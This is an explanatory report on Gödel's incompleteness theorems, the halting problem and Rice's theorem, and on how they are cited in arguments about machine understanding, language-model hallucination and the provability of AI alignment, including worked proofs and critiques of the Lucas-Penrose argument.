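# Gödel's incompleteness theorems in arguments about the limits of language models and the provability of AI safety

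## What Gödel, Turing and Rice proved, and what it takes to apply their results to AI

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine could check. Roughly, any such system that is free of contradiction and can express ordinary arithmetic fails to prove some true statements, including the statement that it is free of contradiction. A few years later Alan Turing proved related limits on what algorithms can do, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended these to nearly every question about how computer programs behave. Logicians regard these results as settled, but there is much less agreement about what they imply for artificial intelligence, and people now cite Gödel for three quite different claims about AI.

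The oldest claim is that AI cannot understand. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that Gödel's theorems prove the mind is not a computer. LSE (2024) reported that the logician Wesley Wrigley rejects this view. This Is World's video with Penrose, *Gödel's theorem debunks the most important AI myth* (2025), applies the idea to machine consciousness. Another claim is that language models, the programs behind chatbots, must make errors. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of "hallucination" (fluent output that is false or unfaithful to the request), argues from Gödel that factual errors would be unavoidable even with complete training data. On safety, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, cites Gödel and Rice to conclude that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly capable AI infallibly,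 completely and in reasonable time. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) infers from Turing and Gödel that complete alignment of AI with human values is unattainable.

### The two incompleteness theorems

The first theorem has three conditions. An algorithm must be able to check which statements are axioms and whether each step of a proof follows the rules. The system must be consistent, which means it never proves both a statement and its negation. And it must contain enough arithmetic. Seven simple axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, known as Robinson arithmetic, are enough. Any system that meets all three conditions is incomplete, meaning its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute.

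The theorem fails if any one of its conditions is removed. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless. A system whose axioms are all the true statements of arithmetic is also complete, but no algorithm can recognise its axioms. A system may also contain too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and that an algorithm can decide every statement in it. More surprisingly, the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations is also complete, as is Euclidean geometry. A system can therefore be rich or useful without the theorem applying to it.

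The second theorem requires a little more arithmetic. Its conclusion is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Both theorems concern proof within one particular system, which popular accounts often omit. The headline of *Why some mathematical theorems will always be unprovable* (Bischoff, 2026) suggests that some truths cannot be proved by any means. *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) states more carefully that for any choice of axioms, some true statements do not follow from *those* axioms. Other axioms may prove them. The result is still not trivial, because the theorem also covers ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. Proving the arithmetical truths that ZFC cannot prove would require methods that mathematicians do not currently accept as routine.

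### A worked example: Peano arithmetic

Let T be Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It consists of Robinson arithmetic plus induction: if 0 has a property, and if n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. T has one induction axiom for each property that a formula of T can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can recognise each by its form.

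Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every sequence of formulas, so that a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back. Facts about proofs can then be expressed as facts about numbers. A machine can check whether sequence number x is a proof in T of formula number y, and T has enough arithmetic to prove the right answer for any two particular numbers. Prov(y) stands for the formula "some number codes a proof in T of formula number y".

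The next step produces something close to self-reference. Let N(x) be the formula "putting the number x in place of the variable in formula number x yields a sentence that T does not prove". N(x) has a code number of its own, say k. Now put k in place of x, and call the resulting sentence G. G amounts to the claim that putting k into formula number k yields a sentence that T does not prove. But formula number k is N(x), and putting k into it yields G. So T proves

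G if and only if not Prov(g),

where g is the code number of G. This is the Gödel sentence of T. People often gloss it as a sentence that says "I am not provable", which is a handy summary, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution with it. What T proves is that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, which is less than sameness of meaning.

Suppose that T proved G. Then some number would code that proof, T could verify this, and T would prove Prov(g). By the equivalence above, T would also prove the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Hence if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G.

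T does not refute G either. If it did, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving for each particular number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, that that number does not. A consistent theory could still do this, so Gödel assumed a slightly stronger property that rules it out. T has this property because its axioms are true of the numbers. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence that T can neither prove nor refute as long as T is consistent.

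Now look again at the argument that T does not prove G. It is elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, and under the coding it becomes elementary reasoning about numbers, which is what T is for. Write Con(T) for the arithmetical sentence "T does not prove 0 = 1". With some labour one can carry out the whole argument inside T, and the result is that T proves

if Con(T), then G.

Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, identifies this formalization as the essential step in the proof of the second theorem. Given this step, if T proved Con(T), it would also prove G. A consistent T cannot prove G, so it cannot prove Con(T).

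From Gödel's argument alone, a human reader learns only that G is true if T is consistent, and T proves this too. To conclude that G is true, the reader needs an independent reason to believe that T is consistent. For Peano arithmetic, one such reason is the consistency proof Gerhard Gentzen gave in 1936. It uses a stronger principle of induction, which by the second theorem Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove.

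Finally, we can add G to T as a new axiom. The new system, T + G, proves G in one line by citing the axiom. It is consistent, because T does not refute G. It also proves Con(T), since T proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent. But T + G is still a consistent system with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic for the first theorem to apply. It therefore has its own Gödel sentence, which concerns provability in T + G. Adding that sentence produces another incomplete system, and no list of new axioms that an algorithm can generate will complete arithmetic.

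### Halting, Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem

In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) reached results about algorithms that he called "superficially similar" to Gödel's. The best-known result of this family is that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops.

To prove this, suppose such an algorithm existed, and call it H. Use H to write a program q that takes the text of any program p as input. q runs H to find out whether p would stop if given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, q loops forever; if the answer is no, q stops. Now run q on its own text. It stops exactly when H's answer is no, so H is wrong about q, contrary to the assumption that H is always right. This is a diagonal argument, meaning one that builds an object that differs from every item on a list, or a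 program that does the opposite of what is predicted of it. Gödel's construction of G is also of this kind.

Strictly speaking, neither the halting problem nor this proof appears in Turing's paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, trace the familiar argument to a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene and the name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no algorithm can tell whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent to proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that, with that qualification, it is reasonable to credit Turing with the result.

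Rice's theorem generalises the result. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. "Behaviour" here means which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The theorem does not cover questions about the program's text. For example, Gumbau Mezquita notes that an algorithm can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Gumbau Mezquita rightly adds that safety is a question about behaviour.

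Löb's theorem, from 1955, is that a formal system of the kind the second theorem covers proves "if this system proves A, then A is true" only for those statements A that it already proves. A sound system, one that proves only true statements, therefore cannot prove every sentence of that form, even though all of them are true. The second theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1, because the sentence is then equivalent to the claim that the system is consistent.

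### Unprovable statements and undecidable problems

Logicians use the word "undecidable" in two senses. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* (2020) applies it in one sentence to both the continuum hypothesis and the halting problem. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a single statement that ZFC neither proves nor refutes. The halting problem is an infinite class of questions that no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case. In this report, "unprovable" describes single statements, always relative to some system, and "undecidable" describes classes of questions.

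A statement that one formal system cannot prove may be provable in another. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every sequence of numbers of a certain kind eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Its proof uses stronger methods than Peano arithmetic offers.

A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Only a problem that requires one algorithm to answer infinitely many questions can be undecidable.

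The two notions are still connected. If a sound formal system could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does, then an algorithm could solve the halting problem. It would alternate between running the program and checking the system's proofs one by one, until either the program stopped or a proof turned up that it never would. Turing proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem, so every sound formal system must leave unproved at least one true statement that a program never stops, which makes it incomplete.

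### Three questions for any appeal to these results

1. Does the AI system meet the theorem's conditions?
2. Does "some case fails" become "this case fails" or "most cases fail"?
3. Does the limit bind the machine and spare the human?

An automated theorem prover that works within Peano arithmetic meets Gödel's conditions, but it is far from clear that a language model does. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* calls language models "complex formal systems" and concludes from their expressive power that the second theorem applies to them. But a language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. It has no axioms, and nothing in its output marks some sentences as proved. Counting everything it writes as a theorem raises a problem, because Gödel's theorems cover only consistent systems and the same survey lists self-contradiction as one of three main types of model error. The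 research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* reasonably concludes that incompleteness applies to a model only insofar as it operates as a theorem prover.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) tries to check the conditions. It considers a model at one moment, with a fixed context and a rule that always selects the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so that the output is unique. It treats this uniqueness as support for coherence, but uniqueness does not guarantee consistency, since a program's only output can be a contradiction. The paper also acknowledges that a model may be unable to express statements about its own derivations, in which case the question is not well posed. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) offers Gödel only as a "historical analogy" and states that its results do not derive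 from his.

Turing's and Rice's theorems are easier to apply than Gödel's, because a language model running on a computer is a program. The difficulty usually lies in moving from a result about some programs to a conclusion about a particular one. Every proposed halting algorithm fails on at least one program, but Turing's theorem doesn't establish how common such programs are or whether they include one that somebody cares about. Some programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints 0 and stops. Gumbau Mezquita infers from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can evaluate the alignment of an AI able to run any computation. That follows for an algorithm that must handle every such system, but Gumbau Mezquita grants that it is possible to verify one fixed system at one moment.

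Some arguments about error rely on a similar unjustified inference. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* argues that hallucinations must occur because some propositions are undecidable. But T proves neither G nor its negation, so it proves nothing false about G. A model that cannot settle a question could likewise answer "don't know".

People have no known algorithm for the halting problem either, and a mathematician who keeps to the axioms of T will never prove G. Mathematicians accept G by reasoning outside T and relying on T's consistency, and a machine can do the same by working in T + G or a stronger system. A limit that holds only for machines requires a further premise about people, such as that they can always see whether a formal system is consistent. Penrose's argument depends on a premise of this sort, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as highly implausible.

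## The argument that machines cannot understand what mathematicians understand

Penrose first published his case against machine understanding in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and he still defends it. According to a summary of his 2025 interview with This Is World on the website TubeGraph, he called "artificial intelligence" a misnomer because he believes true intelligence requires consciousness, and he suggested "artificial cleverness" instead. He compared AI to mathematics students who are good at repeating what they have learned without understanding it.

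This view predates chatbots. Penrose argued for it in a 2018 talk, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote*, which survives as a rough transcript. He recalled taking a logic course at Cambridge in the 1950s, worried that Gödel had found things nobody could ever prove. He learned that anyone who trusts a set of mechanical proof rules must also believe a certain statement that those rules cannot prove. He concluded that understanding why the rules work goes beyond using them, and that understanding does not follow rules.

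### The argument in steps

The philosopher John Lucas published a version of this argument long before Penrose did. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he reasons that a machine has a definite set of starting assumptions and a definite number of types of operation, so anything it produces as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system. In the argument that follows, "I" stands for any mathematician.

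1. Suppose that my mathematical ability is a formal system F, so that the theorems of F are exactly the statements I can prove.
2. I can see that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, and the Gödel sentence G of a consistent system is true. So I can see that G is true.
4. F is consistent, so it does not prove G.
5. I can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which means that I am not F.

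F could be any system with enough arithmetic, so Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Adding G to the machine's axioms does not help, even if the machine adds Gödel sentences automatically, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which an opponent who thinks the mind is a machine names a particular machine, and Lucas points to a statement it cannot prove. The opponent may revise the machine as often as he likes, but Lucas can answer each revision in the same way.

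Step 4 is Gödel's first theorem, and nobody disputes it. Step 1 involves some idealisation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* mentions the objection that any actual person proves only finitely many things in a lifetime, and a machine could store them all. Lucas answered that the question is what people can do in principle, which seems fair. The logician Solomon Feferman objected in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that mathematicians do not work by deriving the consequences of fixed axioms. A formal system could then be a poor model of mathematical thought even if the brain is a machine of some kind.

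Most of the dispute is about steps 2 and 3. Gödel's proof alone establishes only "if F is consistent, then G", and F proves this too, as the example of Peano arithmetic showed. *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003, a reprint of a 1967 paper) makes the point with an imaginary machine called Maud. Neither Maud nor Lucas can derive Maud's Gödel sentence from Maud's axioms. Lucas instead argues informally that the sentence is true. Maud can give the same argument without violating Gödel's theorems, provided that it does not count the argument as one of its proofs. To do better than Maud, Lucas must know that Maud is consistent.

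Penrose's own example of understanding has a similar problem. In the 2018 talk he described what is recognisably Goodstein's theorem, without naming it, and said that people can see why it is true although ordinary induction does not prove it. But a machine that works in set theory can also prove it, so the example separates people only from machines limited to Peano arithmetic, not from machines in general.

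### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Turing (1950) had already answered this mathematical objection to thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, arguing that although every machine has provable limits, nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of them. The paper also dismisses the mathematician's success against one machine as a "petty triumph", since some other machine could always answer the question. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had pointed out that the theorems apply to machines that are supposed never to make mistakes. Such a machine must leave some questions unanswered, whereas one that may err can answer them all but will get some wrong, much as people do. Lucas replied that he needed to show only that minds differ from machines, not that they are superior, and that a single thing a mind can do and the machine cannot would be enough. That is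 correct, but it assumes that the mind can do that thing.

Some sentences also cause trouble for people, such as C. H. Whiteley's 1962 example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can accept it without difficulty, yet it would be odd to conclude that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) also builds on Gödel, but explicitly disclaims any attempt to separate AI from human reasoning.

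The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument cannot distinguish it from a mind. Lucas answered that human contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". People withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it, and they are not willing to assert just anything. This is a reasonable description of people, but it does not show that the beliefs they keep are consistent. Lucas himself cites naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory.

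Lucas also replies that thought is impossible unless we assume our own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this assumption could be false even if we have to make it. Lucas further argues that a person can use methods from outside a system to argue for its consistency, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic. But in this argument F is supposed to be everything the mathematician can prove, so it is hard to see what outside methods the mathematician could use.

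*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes the same premise by arguing that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert intended, by verifying a procedure that handles derivations one at a time. On this account, the sentence Con(T) from the second theorem is stronger than consistency requires, and machines have no special inability to verify their own consistency. The second theorem still holds, and moving from "the system proves that this derivation contains no contradiction", for each derivation, to "no derivation contains a contradiction" requires trust in the system. But a person who declares Peano arithmetic consistent also relies on some kind of trust, which makes the supposed human advantage look smaller.

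Benacerraf's main result is about a different problem, which is that even a perfectly consistent mathematician can write down a machine's Gödel sentence only if he knows its program. Suppose that a machine W proves everything I can prove, and that I can prove two facts about W: it contains enough arithmetic, and it proves only things I can prove. I prove only truths, so I can now prove that W is consistent. But then W also proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem W is inconsistent. This contradicts the assumption that all its theorems are true.

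So no machine fits the whole description. Lucas concludes that no machine proves everything he can prove. Benacerraf points out that Lucas may instead be a machine so complicated that he cannot find out which one he is. Lucas later replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the Gödel sentence. They might, but writing the sentence down does not give him a reason to believe that the machine is consistent.

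Penrose has tried to deal with both gaps. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that human mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. He also argued that they do not use an unsound or unknowable one. He granted that mathematicians make mistakes, but said that they can recognise and correct them, and his argument is about the standard they use to do so. He argued against unknowable rules in 2018 by saying that natural selection favoured general understanding, because being a mathematician did not help our ancestors when a tiger was about to attack. He therefore thinks it unlikely that evolution gave us an elaborate hidden algorithm for mathematics.

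This argument now rests on plausibility rather than logic, and it looks weaker than it did in 1994. In the same 2018 talk, Penrose remarked that people who train a neural network may have no idea what it is doing. Training therefore produces complicated procedures that nobody can read, and some of them now do advanced mathematics. The parallel with evolution is imperfect because language models are trained on a great deal of mathematics.

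### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, meant to work without the premise that I can see that F is sound by inspecting it. Suppose that I am F. I trust my own reasoning, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". F′ must then be sound too, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes this step from Penrose. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ is supposed to capture this sort of reasoning, so F′ should prove G(F′). Penrose concludes from this contradiction that I am not F.

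The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know we are sound, and that it arises whether or not we are machines. If I know I am sound, I know that everything I establish is true. A diagonal argument gives a sentence D that is true if and only if I cannot establish D. If I could establish D, it would be true, and so I could not establish it. Hence I cannot establish D, so D is true. But this reasoning establishes D, which contradicts the conclusion that I cannot establish it.

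This derivation involves no formal system or computer, so it would be just as much a problem for an immaterial soul that was certain of its own soundness. When Penrose derives a contradiction from "I am F" and "I am sound", he therefore has no particular reason to reject "I am F". He could object that "what I can establish" is too vague to define D, but his own argument also needs that notion to be precise.

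Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism* (1998) that Penrose's case depends on key terms that shift between a precise and an imprecise sense. The logician Peter Koellner gave the most detailed formal treatment in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized* (2018). Penrose's second argument needs a concept of truth that applies to sentences about truth itself. Without restrictions, such a concept produces the paradox of "this sentence is false". Koellner examined the argument within a formal theory of truth that avoids the paradox and found that the argument relies on statements the theory treats as indeterminate.

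Penrose answered his early critics in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow* (1996). He accepted some of Feferman's technical corrections but did not think they affected his conclusion. He has not given up the second argument since. An episode of the podcast Philosophical Trials discusses why he still holds it when so many mathematical logicians reject it.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. According to Slebioda (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. "Absolutely" means that no human mind could ever find a proof that settles them, whatever axioms it used.

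Suppose that all the arithmetical statements human mathematicians could prove with unlimited time are true. If no machine can list exactly these statements, then the mind surpasses every machine, at least in arithmetic. If some machine can list them, they are the theorems of a sound formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which it neither proves nor refutes, so no human could prove or refute it either.

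This argument avoids the weak point in Lucas's, because nobody has to know which machine matches human mathematical ability or see that the machine is sound. It still relies on the idealised notion of everything that people could ever prove. The two possibilities are also compatible, since minds could surpass all machines and still face some unsolvable problems. The unsolvable problem might also be dull. The argument supplies the Gödel sentence of a program that captures all human mathematical ability, and that sentence might be far too long to read.

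Gödel was inclined to believe that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think his theorems proved it. He allowed that a machine could equal human mathematical intuition, although people could not prove that it did. Benacerraf's argument reaches much the same conclusion.

### The record of AI in mathematics

In Patel's 1995 interview with him, *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose said it was "simply wrong" to think that neural networks, if trained long enough, would develop qualities that look like human understanding. Neural networks have since produced serious mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the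 proof.

Another case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. Unlike the OpenAI result, the theorem was not new, but the agents had to get every step right in a form that a machine could check.

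These results refute the prediction that machines could not do mathematics of this kind. If "qualities that look like human understanding" means what mathematicians can observe in a piece of work, Penrose's 1995 prediction was also wrong. The results do not refute Lucas, who wrote in 1961 that machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect and still have one weakness. A computer-checked proof is a derivation in a formal system, so Gödel's theorem never ruled one out. Neither achievement involved a machine proving its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent machine to which the theorem applies can do. Lucas's argument fails because he gives no good reason to think that people can do any better with their own Gödel sentences.

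It is harder to say whether such systems *understand* mathematics. Slebioda asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 three questions about Gödel's theorem and machines. The answers were logically consistent and technically accurate, but Slebioda judged that the models were reproducing familiar explanations without deeper understanding. Elsewhere, the paper gives better evidence for this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 both mistook a game-show puzzle for the Monty Hall problem, in which the host opens a losing door before offering a switch. In Slebioda's version the host opens no door, so switching gives no advantage, but both models recommended it. Errors like this are a fair reason to doubt how well those models understood the question, but they have nothing to do with Gödel, and later models may not make them. If correct answers never count as evidence of understanding, however, no mathematical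 achievement could show that a model understands.

Penrose discounts correct answers because he holds that understanding requires consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes the Gödelian argument among objections about inputs and outputs, according to which consciousness involves something that no digital computer can compute. Mathematical performance is relevant to that claim, but much less relevant to another that is easily confused with it, that a computer could give all the right answers and still experience nothing.

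The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a blog post from September, that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build in self-reference to achieve this. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem because they learned to discuss everything else. Aaronson counts this against Penrose and against Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had led many readers to expect that self-reference would be the key to intelligence. One commenter objected that developers use models to supervise the training of other models, which is at least a limited form of self-reference. Aaronson allows that self-reference might emerge in a model without anyone designing it, but he doubts that this is a useful way to think about language models.

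Aaronson concedes, however, that consciousness remains extremely mysterious. He writes that, for all we know, Penrose could be right that it depends on exotic physics that brains can use and digital computers cannot. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The link to microtubules does not come from Gödel's theorems. Penrose told Patel in 1995 that, even without the Gödelian argument, consciousness does not fit into physics as we understand it. Other sceptics about conscious AI do not start from Gödel. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) appeal to evidence from neuroscience that intelligence is not enough for subjective experience.

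## Theorems that adapt Gödel's proof to language models

Some researchers apply Gödel's theorems to language models by treating a model as a formal system. Others borrow only his method, the diagonal argument, and use it to prove new theorems about programs that answer questions. These theorems are better justified than the direct applications, but they prove less than people often claim when citing them.

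### Treating a language model as a formal system

The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* argues that a language model is a formal system and so cannot prove its own consistency, which makes logical inconsistencies in its output unavoidable. The premise that a model is a formal system is doubtful, because a model has no axioms. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would not follow, since Peano arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. A better reason to expect contradictions, which the survey also gives, is that a model picks each token before generating the rest of its answer. This reason is unrelated to Gödel's theorems, and a model can reread a draft and correct it.

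The survey also argues from undecidability that no model can always identify what a user wants. The usual way to prove a problem undecidable is to show that an algorithm for it would also solve a problem already known to be undecidable, such as whether a given machine accepts a given input. Here, that would require a rule for turning any question about whether a machine accepts an input into a question about what a user wants. The survey gives no such rule and stipulates that the two questions have the same answer.

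A language model can use more than one set of axioms. It can write a proof in Peano arithmetic, then switch to set theory to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It can also send its proofs to an external program, such as Lean, that checks formal proofs step by step. The checker rejects invalid steps whatever else the model has written, so the model itself need not be consistent. Gödel's theorems apply to the formal system that the checker implements, but they do not limit which system the model can use next.

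The word "incomplete" has caused confusion too. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 argument by Banerjee and colleagues, which invokes Gödel to argue that a model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. But training data are incomplete because they lack some facts, whereas Gödel's term describes a formal system that can neither prove nor refute some statement. The paper's own impossibility theorems do not depend on Gödel. They concern parts of a model that compete over the same fact, and they imply that the combined answer, even if true, can be more confident than the parts justify.

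### The theorem that errors are inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a program that takes any string of text and always returns another, rather than as a formal system. A "ground truth" function f assigns one correct answer to every string, and f may be any function a program can compute. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f on at least one string. The paper proves that for any list of models a program can generate, there is such an f on which every model in the list hallucinates. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so further training does not prevent this.

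The proof is a diagonal argument, and three models with three yes-or-no questions are enough to show how it works.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Correct answers (f) | no | yes | yes |

For each question, the correct answer is defined as the opposite of the bold answer on the diagonal. Model A is then wrong about question 1, B about question 2 and C about question 3. The procedure is the same for an infinite list of models and questions.

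The questions in the table have no content, and the proof defines the correct answers from the models' answers. A is also wrong about question 2, and C about question 1, but the argument did not require this. If we instead pair A with question 2, B with question 3 and C with question 1, the correct answers become no, yes, no. A is then wrong about every question, and C only about question 1. The argument guarantees that each model makes at least one error, but it does not determine which questions a model gets wrong or how many. It also does not rule out a perfect model for a given f. With the original pairing, a fourth model that answered no, yes, yes would make no mistakes. In the infinite case f is computable, so some program answers every question correctly, but that program is not on the list.

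Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which each model fails on infinitely many questions. They define the correct answer to question n so that it differs from the answers the first n models give. The tenth model, for example, is then wrong about every question from the tenth onwards.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" concludes that real models must hallucinate because its formal world is part of the real one. This step is weak because the theorem shows only that every model on a given list hallucinates for some possible ground-truth function f, and the actual facts need not match that f.

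The theorem does have consequences for computing time. Existing models answer in polynomial time, which means roughly that doubling the length of a question multiplies the time by no more than a fixed factor. A program can list all such models, so there is a computable f that none of them can compute, and computing that f must take longer than polynomial time. One natural task of this kind is deciding statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. The time needed grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, so a model limited to polynomial time cannot decide all of these statements correctly. Incompleteness is not the reason, because the theory is complete. Xu and colleagues add that their result for models trained on examples does not apply to models that use search engines, databases or calculators, because these tools can supply information about f that the examples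 lack.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the theorem and conclude that models free of hallucination are "mathematically impossible". (Their proof of the stronger version has an error. It pairs each model with only one question, so it guarantees only one failure. The original proof works.) They also give an argument that doesn't rely on choosing the correct answers to make the model fail. Suppose a model must say yes or no to every question about whether a program halts on a given input. If it were wrong only finitely often, we could correct its errors with a finite table and obtain an algorithm for the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, so the model must be wrong infinitely often. This is a sound result about a real class of questions, but it depends on the model having to answer. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a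 model could refuse, and object that refusing reveals incompleteness. That is true, but a model can leave questions unanswered without making any errors.

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the tenth fails on infinitely many questions, but fewer than one query in a thousand is about any of them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) build on this observation in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative theorem by showing that a single uncomputable ground truth makes every computable model fail on infinitely many questions. They then prove that enough correct training examples, drawn from the same distribution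 as users' questions, can make the probability of error as small as one likes. This holds for any ground truth that gives every question at least one acceptable answer.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises short questions and their answers, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. Such a program is impractical, so the theorem gives little indication of how often real models err. It does show that the diagonal argument is compatible with a negligible error rate. Suzuki and colleagues therefore attribute the errors that matter in practice to data and algorithms. They also handle unprovable statements sensibly, accepting "neither provable nor refutable in ZFC" as a correct answer to the question of whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

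### What changes when a model may abstain

If model B in the table answered "don't know" to question 2, it would still hallucinate under the original definition, because "don't know" differs from the correct answer, which is yes. But B would have said nothing false. If only false answers count as errors, a model that always abstains makes none, and the theorem no longer holds for every model.

Xu and colleagues accept this, but reply that a useful model must eventually answer something outside its training data, and that some choice of f makes that answer wrong. People's answers might also be wrong when the evidence does not settle a question. The diagonal argument uses only the list of answers, so three people could replace the three models in the table.

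Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple counterexample to inevitability. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate the statistics of their training text and have had no further training. For these models they prove that

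error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the model is wrong when used to tell valid statements from errors in an equal mix of the two. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because every correct date has 364 incorrect ones. Ordinary pretraining also keeps δ small.

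Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones it has not seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, base models should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The estimate uses Turing's idea that the share of items seen once indicates how much remains unseen. The formula also implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ, which further training can produce by teaching the model to abstain.

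Whether developers train models to abstain depends partly on how tests are graded. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 90%.

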